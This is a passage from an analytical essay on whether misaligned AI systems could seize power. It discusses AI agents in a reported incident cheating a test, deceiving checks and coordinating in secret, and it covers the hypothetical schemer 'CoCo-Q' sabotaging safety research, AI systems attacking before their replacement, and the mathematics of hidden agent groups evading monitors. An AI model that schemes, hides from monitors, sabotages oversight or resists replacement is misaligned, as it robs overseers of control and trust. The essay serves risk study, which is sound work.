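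A different part of the paper is more of a problem for her argument. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because AI does best at work that is easy to check. That could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software alongside slow progress in messier fields. A successor built this way might be much better at what its predecessor already did well and hardly better at stealth or strategy. They add that narrow progress could spill over, for example if an AI researcher discovered a way for models to learn from very little experience, but without such a spillover a successor could still have the weakness that limited its predecessor.

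Progress could also come in spurts. If AI improves one part of the training process but people must still improve another, the part left to people eventually limits overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum speed can only get twice as fast, however good the programmer.

The company would train the successor for its own purposes, so the new model might not share an earlier model's goals. A system that tried to build a loyal successor would have to give an AI system the right goals, a problem human researchers have not solved. Recruiting the new model after training might be easier. Cotra mentions that agents based on a different model found the message board that the July agents had left behind and built on their work, which is some evidence that help can pass from one model to another. But the later agents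 seem to have had a similar test to pass, so they did not need to adopt another model's goal. A model with a different task might have ignored the board or reported it.

### Running many copies

A company can run thousands of copies of the same model in parallel. According to Raj, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. If a model is skilled at hacking, every copy has the same skill immediately, while a human conspiracy would have to train each hacker separately.

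A single agent can also become more capable, to some extent, by using more computing to think for longer or try more things. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at its simulated attacks. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it neared that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it.

How much the copies add depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Let p be the chance that one copy solves a problem, n the number of copies, and q the chance that all of them share a flaw that makes the problem impossible for them. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

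(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If p is 10% and q is 40%, figures chosen only for illustration, ten copies succeed 39% of the time and a thousand copies 60% of the time. A million copies would do no better than a thousand, because adding copies makes up for bad luck but doesn't correct a mistake that every copy makes. The agents in the July incident made a mistake of this kind. Cotra recounts that they had a way to cheat within hours, then spent five days trying to deceive a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

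Shared thinking also has an advantage for the system. A human conspiracy usually becomes more fragile with each new member, since any of them might lose their nerve or talk. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggests that copies of one model with similar instructions are "like one guy, really", so if one decides to join a plot, the rest probably will. He thinks companies might be safer using several independently trained models, because one that doesn't share the plotters' training would be more likely to report what it saw.

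Even perfectly loyal copies leave traces. If each of 1,000 hidden agents independently has a 0.1% chance per week of giving the group away, the chance that people discover the group within a week is 63%. With 100 agents, it is about 10%. Even a small group's risk adds up over time, which is consistent with METR's finding that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have avoided detection indefinitely. A group small enough to stay hidden may therefore be too small to accomplish much.

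How quickly people would notice hidden agents depends on how closely they monitor them. Every action by the agents on Anthropic's platform passes through an automatic monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags around 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Automated systems therefore make nearly all the judgements. If they work well, very few hidden agents could survive for long, but if they share a blind spot with the agents they watch, the small amount of human review would provide little protection.

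### Objections to the argument

Several people replied to Cotra that she had not explained how a takeover would end. One listed possible means, including robots, biological or nuclear weapons, an independent industrial base, and people simply giving AI systems everything they need, and said that most of these would not be available within six months. This does not count against her forecast, which was of a rogue deployment, but it is a much stronger objection to the last step in her route to takeover. To get from control of an AI company to control of a country, she assumes that governments and armed forces will have come to depend on the company's models. They may well do so, but that is a prediction about people's choices over years, and nothing in the July incident tests it.

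Another reply was to ask why companies could not run such agents on machines with no connection to anything else. This is a good suggestion, and companies could do it for a dangerous test. It is harder to do with agents that carry out a company's daily research, because they are useful only if they can reach its code, computers and other agents.

It is also uncertain whether the July agents were rogue in any lasting sense. They may only have been trying very hard to complete their task, and used secrecy and cooperation to that end. If so, their motive would end with the task, and it is unclear why they would maintain a hidden deployment through several generations of models. Cotra replies that agents might launch others whose whole job was to help them cheat, and that such a group could gradually turn towards preserving itself. This is possible, but it is the least supported step in her argument,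 because the agents she studied never had the permissions to start such a group.

Patel suspects that AI research will not drive itself at full speed until the 2030s, though he still finds the basic story alarming. Cotra concedes that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, but she does not think they would obviously catch a group that needed twice as long.

This disagreement depends on how likely people are to find the group each month. If that chance is a constant h, the group survives t months with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. At 10% a month, it lasts six months 53% of the time and two years 8% of the time. At 1% a month, it lasts two years 79% of the time. Doubling the wait squares the chance of survival, which lowers it a lot when it is middling and very little when it is close to one. Cotra's view therefore requires either that detection is unlikely from the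 start or that it becomes less likely as better models join. A company that stepped up its searches over time would raise h.

In her scenario, current models supply the foothold, and later models, which may not have the same weaknesses, make the takeover attempt. This could work even if today's models would fail to seize power themselves. Ruling it out would require evidence that people would find and remove the foothold before better models could use it, which depends as much on the company's vigilance as on the model's abilities.

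## Whether a system too weak to succeed would try

Cotra's scenario depends on today's models being patient enough to leave the takeover attempt to later ones. A less patient system would attack with the abilities it had, so its weaknesses would matter a great deal.

Whether an early attempt would fail depends partly on which system makes it. Judging by METR's evidence, a 2026 model picked at random and told to seize power would very probably fail. But a system that understood its limits might never try, so the systems that do try would not be typical. Some may be strong enough to win, while others may overestimate themselves, or expect to lose but have no better option. The first attempt is likely to fail only if overconfident or desperate systems act before capable ones exist.

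### The most optimistic plotter moves first

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that AIs too weak to take over will try anyway. The title refers to a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed. AIs secretly planning takeovers would have a similar problem. Each would have to guess how much preparation it needs, and the one with the most optimistic guess would attack first, however sensible the others are.

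In titotal's simplest model, 1,000 AI systems start plotting at the same moment. Each needs 10 years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, say 80%. Their estimates of that time follow a normal distribution with a mean (μ) of 10 years and a standard deviation (σ) of 2, so about two-thirds of them are within two years of the truth. The expected date of the first attack is the expected lowest estimate:

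E[first attack] = μ − σ × mₙ

Here mₙ is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean and the lowest of n independent estimates. It grows with n because a larger group is more likely to include someone very wrong.

| Independent plotters | mₙ | Expected first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 years |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 0 | 10 years |

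titotal ran simulations and reports the most common result instead of the average, which gives slightly later dates: about 3.8 years for 1,000 plotters and 7.5 for ten. Either way, even a small group contains someone who moves too soon. With ten plotters, the chance that nobody attacks before year 10 is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With three it is 12.5%.

The model gives the date of the first attack but not its chance of success. A system that attacks after 3.5 years instead of 10 might have almost no chance or a 40% chance, depending on how much the later years of preparation would help. titotal assumes that bad forecasters will also be bad at conquest. That is plausible for a system that is mediocre at everything, but an uneven system could badly misjudge its chances and still be superb at hacking.

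In a second version of the model, developers release new systems over five years. As the systems improve, the preparation time they actually need falls from 10 years to 1, and the spread of their estimates of that time falls from 3 years to 1. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that attacked 7.6 years too soon. The less capable systems are released first, and the more capable ones arrive too late to stop them from revealing the threat.

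But titotal also found a case where a competent system attacks first. If developers release systems over 50 years, and the earliest ones need 100 years of preparation, an early system that underestimates this by 20 years still plans to wait 80. Better systems overtake it long before then. When titotal cut the initial requirement to 70 years, the first attack was premature again. So a competent system attacks first only if abilities improve quickly and the early systems' errors are not too large. If takeover is so hard that even an overconfident system can tell it is far from ready, premature attempts may never happen.

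### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

The 1,000 plotters in titotal's model make their estimates independently, which is unrealistic if most of them are copies of one model with the same flaws. If the correlation between any two estimates is ρ, the formula becomes

E[first attack] = μ − σ × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ

With ρ at 0.9, a thousand plotters attack after just under 8 years on average, about the same as four independent ones. Adding more copies barely changes that average. titotal counts successive versions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as separate systems, which raises the number of plotters, but versions from one developer probably share errors too.

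The shared part of the error remains, though, and it shifts the whole group, with a standard deviation of 1.9 years in this example. If the copies are all too optimistic, they will all attack early and at about the same time, which would be much more dangerous than an attack by a single copy. If that attack failed, there would also be few better-prepared plotters left for the failure to expose.

The assumption that the estimates are right on average matters even more. Suppose every system underestimates the preparation it needs by 30%, so that the mean estimate is 7 years instead of 10. A single plotter would then attack three years too soon on average, even without a large group or an unusually foolish member. titotal's conclusion can therefore hold despite the objection about copies if AI systems are generally overconfident.

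### A system that knows it cannot win

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who later worked at Anthropic, argued the opposite in a 2020 post on homogeneous takeoff. He expected the advanced AI systems in use at any one time to be much alike. Training a model costs far more than running it, so companies would run many copies of the same one, and rivals would license it or imitate its developer's methods. If one such system had hidden aims, nearly all would, and they could easily coordinate and wait for the best moment to act. People would therefore be unlikely to see a clumsy attempt first.

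The researchers Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo debated in the comments whether this would require a sudden jump in ability. Shah thought it would, because groups of AI systems should improve gradually, as single systems do, and a group that was only moderately good at deception would get caught. He also thought that if a developer was about to replace a system, the system might try a plan it knew was unlikely to work.

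Kokotajlo replied that people might never see a failed attempt even if every ability improved gradually. He distinguished between the abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to judge whether one could currently take over. If the last two mature first, a system will keep quiet until it can win, and the first attempt will succeed. He compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who dislike their captain don't suddenly get better at hiding it, but they have every reason to say nothing until enough of the crew is on their side.

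Shah accepted that the first takeover attempt might succeed, but he gave this less weight than Kokotajlo did because he expected people to discover lesser deceptions first. His estimates assumed that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the harm in question. He gave a 90% chance to incidents comparable to crimes, such as an AI system embezzling from the company it ran. He gave 60% to a major incident, such as an AI system secretly planning and carrying out the bombing of a building, and 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world. So even Shah, the more optimistic of the two, thought people would probably not see a takeover attempt fail.

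Kokotajlo's argument depends on the order in which AI systems gain abilities, which is hard to predict when those abilities are uneven. The 2026 models don't obviously fit his order, since they are better at hacking than at stealth or strategic judgement. If hacking and AI research keep improving faster than self-knowledge, a system could for a time be able to do serious harm but unable to tell that a takeover attempt would fail. A system that waits, as Kokotajlo describes, becomes more likely if self-knowledge catches up before that point.

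### The incentive to act before replacement

A system might attempt a takeover even if it knew it would probably fail. Developers replace their models often, and a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) may expect its replacement to have different aims. It could then prefer a poor chance of success now to no chance later.

Whether it would be better depends on the alternatives. Let p be the chance of success as the system itself estimates it, and a the value of its best alternative, as a fraction of what success would be worth. Let f be whatever it could still expect after a failed attempt, on the same scale. A system that maximises expected value attacks when

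p + (1 − p) × f > a

A failed attempt would expose the system and put people on guard, so f is probably close to zero. If a is also zero, any chance of success is worth taking. titotal gives the example of a system that attacks at million-to-one odds because the prize is so large, though he doubts that such fanatical maximisers will exist.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what the alternatives might be. In the paper, a schemer is a misaligned model that acts strategically while appearing cooperative. An early schemer is one with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor.

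Redwood illustrates this with a fictional model, CoCo-Q, that automates software engineering at an AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to take power but knows that it can't. It mostly does its assigned work, but it quietly sabotages some safety research and looks for opportunities to seize control. It finds security flaws, but none of them leads to a plan worth the risk of getting caught, so it never makes an attempt. That December, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

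CoCo-Q waits, but waiting helps it only if the later model's victory would serve CoCo-Q's aims. Redwood considers three ways this could happen and finds problems with each. The successor might end up with the same goals by default, but that would not help a model that cares about its own survival or wellbeing. The successor might reward its predecessor for helping, but the two could not agree on terms in advance. Or the predecessor might shape the successor's training, but it would have to solve in secret a problem that the company had failed to solve in the open.

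A scheming AI system could also make a deal with people. Under Redwood's proposal, the company would offer the system money in return for revealing its misalignment, stopping its sabotage and helping to make later models safe. Since an AI system cannot sign a contract, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented its interests. Most of it would stay in escrow until people had better tools to check whether the system had kept the agreement. Redwood's main worry is that the system might not believe the offer, since people have reasons to break such a promise and developers already train models on invented facts.

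A small error in a system's estimate of its own chances could change its decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose CoCo-Q thinks a later model has a 20% chance of taking over and a 10% chance of sharing its goals. Waiting is then worth 2% of a victory. Suppose people also offer it 5% of what it wants, and it thinks they are 50% likely to keep their word. The deal is worth 2.5%. CoCo-Q would take the deal if it correctly put its own chance of taking over at 1%, but would attack if it overestimated that chance at 4%.

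The deal looks better to a system that would be satisfied with a modest amount. Redwood gives the example of one that cares about some easily met notion of its own wellbeing, which would have little reason to risk a takeover attempt. However, Redwood also suggests that developers vary the training between generations so that misaligned models are less likely to share goals. This makes waiting less valuable, so a company that did it without also offering a credible deal might push an early schemer towards a desperate attempt.

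All of this assumes that the model has lasting aims of its own. A model that aims only to finish its current task has no reason to resist being replaced, and the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face may have been like that.

### What models know about their own chances

Several of these arguments depend on whether AI systems can judge their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this in three experiments on models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

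In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, then tried to solve them. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but GPT and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

The second experiment is closer to a decision about whether to act. A model received nine offers of work, one after another. For each task it accepted, it earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Each model went through 512 such sequences and could see how its earlier tasks had turned out.

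All the models remained overconfident even after repeated failures, but some changed their behaviour. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the rate a model with perfect self-knowledge would reach. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they chose badly because those estimates were too high. Many of the larger models were also averse to risk, so a small fall in confidence could make them accept far fewer offers.

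This result suggests that such models would follow something like the inequality above, but with an inflated p. Overconfidence would make them more likely to attack, and risk aversion would make them less likely to. The result also suggests that fairly small improvements in self-knowledge could make a model much more cautious.

In the third experiment, ten model configurations worked on 499 longer software tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and updated their estimates after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

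*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) found even larger errors on 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each model, one agent attempted the task and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. The gap between estimated and actual success was largest for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its average estimate after reviewing the finished work was 77%, but the actual success rate was 22%.

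| Model | Predicted success, after reviewing the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's estimates before the work began were even higher, averaging 99%. Claude's were less consistent. As it watched an attempt unfold, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its true success rate. But its confidence fell more on attempts that succeeded (by 46 percentage points) than on attempts that failed (by 38), so the drop did not indicate that an attempt was going wrong.

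The study also suggests that different models make similar mistakes. The three models, each trained by a different company, predicted in advance whether an attempt would succeed. They agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. This makes titotal's large group of independent plotters less plausible, but it supports the other route to his conclusion, in which nearly every system is too optimistic.

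Copies of one model may still disagree if they have different instructions. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. On one task, a reviewer told to find problems gave a faulty repair a 25% chance of being right, compared with 85% from an ordinary reviewer. A company that runs thousands of copies with different prompts would therefore get somewhat different estimates from them, though the study doesn't show how much the copies would differ on a larger decision.

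Both studies used models that are now old, and neither covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The trend among Claude models in the first experiment gives some reason to think newer ones judge their own abilities more accurately. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration, the match between predicted and actual success, could improve rapidly.

### From repairing software to seizing power

A decision to seize power differs from an estimate about a repair in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

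The models in these studies had little reason to be careful. Nothing depended on the model's estimate in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, and the losses in Barkan and colleagues' second experiment were a few simulated dollars. A system considering a takeover could think for much longer and ask other copies to find flaws in the plan. It could also know from these papers that models like it tend to be overconfident. Takeover is so much harder than fixing a bug that even an overconfident model might put its chances near zero. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour, since a model that can't tell when it will fail is bad at choosing when to act.

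However, the difficulty of a takeover may not make a model cautious enough. Xu and colleagues, cited by Barkan and colleagues, found that models' confidence responds less to a question's difficulty than people's does. If this also holds for plans, a model's estimates of its chances will be least accurate for the hardest ones.

The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious after seeing its own failures, but a system cannot fail at several takeovers and learn from them. Records of past results also make optimism easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues used them to make a simple statistical adjustment to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, which cut the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. Nobody has such a record for takeover attempts. A cautious system could lower all its estimates, but it still wouldn't know which of its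 plans were good.

Models are particularly bad at telling their good work from their bad. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a reviewer shown a successful repair and a failed one gave the successful one a higher chance of success only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspect that seeing a plausible solution makes a reviewer less critical. On one task, an agent that had read only the description estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, while an agent that saw the finished code, which failed, estimated 82%. A model judging its own detailed takeover plan might find it persuasive for the same reason.

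A system might also attempt a takeover through a series of small steps, each of which seemed likely to work, without ever making one big decision to seize power. If there were ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, a system that judged them one at a time would feel confident throughout, even though the whole plan had only a 35% chance. The Sonnet models that grew more confident on tasks they were failing would be poor at noticing when to stop.

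It would be wrong to read the two studies as a forecast of an attack, since neither tested anything like one.

Barkan and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by having models estimate their chances of success in exercises where they try to get past a monitoring system. The evidence so far makes a premature attempt by a misaligned model more plausible than Kokotajlo's argument implies, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely one is.

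### Whether a clumsy failure would alert people

A warning shot is a visible failure or attack, short of catastrophe, that alerts people to a danger. If weak systems attack early and fail, the value of that failure depends on whether people treat it as a warning.

titotal expects that they would. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power despite what he considers a surprisingly low death toll. An AI system that deliberately killed people would frighten the public at least as much. He considers the objection that a laughable first attack might reassure people instead, and replies that this would be a problem only if there were few rogue systems. If a second, stronger attack followed, and then a third, people would understand what was happening.

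That reply is weakest in the situation Hubinger described. If most AI systems are copies of a few models, there may be no series of steadily stronger attacks. There might be one weak attempt, then a long period without any while better systems waited.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a failed attempt by a weak system would reassure people because it would look amateurish, perhaps even adorable, like a small child making a death threat. People can also draw opposite lessons from a near miss. After the Cold War's close calls with nuclear weapons, some concluded that they had been lucky and should be more careful, while others concluded that the danger must be exaggerated because nothing bad had happened.

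People could also take a disaster seriously and learn the wrong thing from it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any AI that fails visibly will be much weaker than the kind they fear most. After such a failure, AI companies could say that the answer is a smarter model that would not make such mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. They concede that a minor AI disaster might provoke a strong response, but only if people in government had already prepared one.

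According to a 2026 analysis, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an event produces effective action only if it happens early enough, makes a strong impression, and is sudden and surprising. People must also blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development, and a workable policy must already be available. The analysis applies most of these conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. After a cyberattack, for instance, people might buy more AI for defence.

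The analysis leaves autonomous rogue AI for future work, but its tests suggest how a failed takeover attempt would differ. People could more easily blame AI for the attempt than for a pandemic, whose origin might never become clear. The attempt would also be harder to present as a reason to build more of the same systems. It is less certain to surprise people, because those who had read about many smaller incidents might see it as one more, and a company could describe it as a malfunction. A separate question is whether the incidents of 2026 have already worked as warnings or have made people used to such news.

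Some evidence suggests that even a striking result would not change sceptics' views much. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study associated with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The finding that would have mattered most to their disagreement was an AI system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, so they would still think it very unlikely. Palisade's experiment has since shown an AI system copying itself on poorly defended machines, but not avoiding shutdown.

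People's reaction to a failed attempt would probably depend more on how much harm it did than on how clever it looked. The historical examples titotal gives involved deaths, and people would take an attempt that killed hundreds seriously even if it was clumsy. A system that hacked a few servers before its operators switched it off might well reassure people, especially if the company that built it was the first to explain what happened.

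## Reliability and recovery from error over long tasks

A system attempting a takeover would have to carry out a plan over weeks or months with nobody to help when something went wrong. Agents still do this kind of work badly, even on jobs of only a few hours, as the OSWorld 2.0 results showed.

A plan could succeed despite mistakes. People often make mistakes and still finish long projects, because they notice and correct most of them. The outcome of an early attempt would depend on how often the system made mistakes and how many it could correct in time.

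### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how AI agents cope with longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, from the length of the task, t:

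P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

T50 is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% success rate.

The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would have finished sooner.

A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

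In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours). The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, although the technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails a good number of tasks, and the best models had begun to solve some of the hardest. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

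METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Megan Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is second-hand and rounded, but it suggests that the 16 hours measured in May is no longer the limit.

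In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. An employee who failed half of all assignments would soon lose the job. He is right that the headline number is a poor measure of reliability. But the consequences of failure matter more here than the exact percentage. A system seeking power might accept odds that no employer would, and one success could be enough if its failures had no consequences for it.

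METR's tasks provide little evidence about how well models recover from mistakes when people are trying to stop them. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. Very few of the tasks punished mistakes, and none involved other agents to cooperate or compete with. An agent that broke something could usually try again, and nobody was looking for the agent. The measured horizons therefore probably overstate how long a plan the same model could carry out against opposition.

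### From a constant failure rate to a falling one

A takeover plan would probably be much longer than any task METR has tested, so an estimate of its chances requires some rule for extending the results. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

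P(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

With a T50 of 16 hours, an agent would complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. It would complete only about 0.1% (2⁻¹⁰) of 160-hour tasks, which span ten half-lives and take about a month of full-time work. If this rule held, any model with a horizon measured in hours would almost always fail at plans lasting months.

Setting P to 0.8 in the rule gives an 80% horizon of 0.32 × T50, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The 3 hours 6 minutes measured for Mythos Preview is at most 0.19 of its 50% horizon, or at most 0.25 if Naam's figure is correct. These are upper limits because the true 50% horizon may exceed 16 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an even wider gap for that model, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50%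 horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

Such low ratios mean that the models fail short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict. They also mean that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Ord has accepted this. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him to give up the constant rate. Hamilton used a more general formula, the Weibull distribution:

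P(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate rule. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | With the human value (k = 0.37) |
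|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 hours | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 1,600 hours | practically zero | 0.002% | 2% |

The change makes a month-long plan about 60 times more likely to succeed, but the chance is still only 6%. It also leaves people with a large advantage on long projects, even over a model with the same 50% horizon. The typical agent in the table would still have almost no chance of completing a plan of 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks.

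All these long-task figures are uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data. METR's curve fits Hamilton's data slightly better than the Weibull formula does. If both curves are made to match the Mythos Preview horizons of 3 hours 6 minutes and 16 hours, the Weibull gives a 160-hour task about one chance in thirty of success, and METR's curve gives it one in eight. The curves also disagree about very short tasks, which a plan made of many small steps would need the model to complete reliably. Ord notes that the length of task a model completes 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the Weibull, and he considers that horizon deeply uncertain.

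The falling failure rate has at least two possible explanations. The beginning of a task may be the riskiest part, since an agent that has understood the problem correctly has less left to get wrong. Or some tasks may suit the agent better than others, as they did for GPT-5. In that case, an agent still on track after ten hours is probably working on a task that suits it, and it may be no more careful in the eleventh hour than it was in the first. If the second explanation is right, a long plan's success depends heavily on whether the system chose a plan that suited it, and models have been poor at predicting which tasks they will complete.

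### What recovery adds

These curves combine the errors an agent makes with the errors it fails to repair. To separate them, suppose a plan has n steps, the system makes an error at each step with probability e, and it repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. If every unrepaired error ruins the plan and the steps are independent, the chance of success is

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

On a plan of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate at each step, a system that repaired none of its errors would succeed about 0.004% of the time. Repairing 90% of them would raise that to 37%, and repairing 99% would raise it to 90%. Going from 90% to 99% would help as much as cutting the error rate to 0.1% while still repairing 90%. A system can therefore get much better at long tasks without becoming more accurate at each step.

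A system has to notice an error before it can fix it. If it notices 95% of its errors and fixes 95% of the ones it notices, it fixes about 90% overall. It would need a success rate of about 99.5% at each step to fix 99% overall. Noticing an error is easy when a program crashes, but much harder when a model has misread someone's intentions and nothing visible goes wrong for a month.

Better recovery seems to have driven much of the progress so far. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons primarily to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. On software tasks, where tests and error messages reveal many mistakes, r has probably risen substantially.

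Errors can also make further errors more likely, which the formula doesn't account for. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple steps and found that a model became more likely to err once its context (the text it can see while it works) contained its own past mistakes. The paper called this effect self-conditioning. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. For Google's small Gemma 3 12B model, taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped.

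Showing the model only its most recent steps helped much more, because it then saw fewer of its old mistakes. This worked because each step in the experiment depended only on the current state, but an agent trying to fix a complicated system needs to remember what it has already tried. A system running a takeover plan could pass the work to a fresh copy with a short set of notes, but the copy would inherit any mistake in the notes without seeing how it arose.

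The 2025 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the same paper found that models which reason at length before answering largely avoided self-conditioning, and the leading models of 2026 all reason this way. But reasoning has not made agents thorough about checking their work. The models examined for OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. The reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study could barely tell a successful software repair from a failed one. Both results suggest that failing to notice errors now limits recovery more than failing to fix them.

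### Errors that nobody can undo

Mistakes in programming are unusually easy to undo, because programmers can restore an earlier version of a file, run the tests again and delete a failed attempt. A takeover attempt would include acts that can't be undone this way. For example, if a security engineer discovers a group of hidden agents, the agents can't make the engineer forget. A message sent to the wrong person, or an attack that causes a visible outage, is just as hard to take back.

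The formula can include such errors. Let u be the share of errors that nobody can repair. Then

P = (1 − e[u + (1 − u)(1 − r)])ⁿ

If a system makes an error on 1% of steps and one error in twenty is irreparable, it would complete a 1,000-step plan only 61% of the time, even if it fixed every other error. Over 5,000 steps, its chance would fall to 8%. Once a system can fix every repairable error, it can improve these odds only by avoiding the irreparable ones.

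These numbers are invented, and u would vary greatly between plans. u is close to zero for a system solving mathematics problems on its own machine, but it could be high for one impersonating an employee, since a single strange message might start an investigation. Staff might dismiss a slip as an ordinary malfunction, but the system might be unable to detect whether they had. If nobody reacted, it could mean that nobody had noticed, or that investigators were watching quietly to learn more.

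### How agents do on open-ended work

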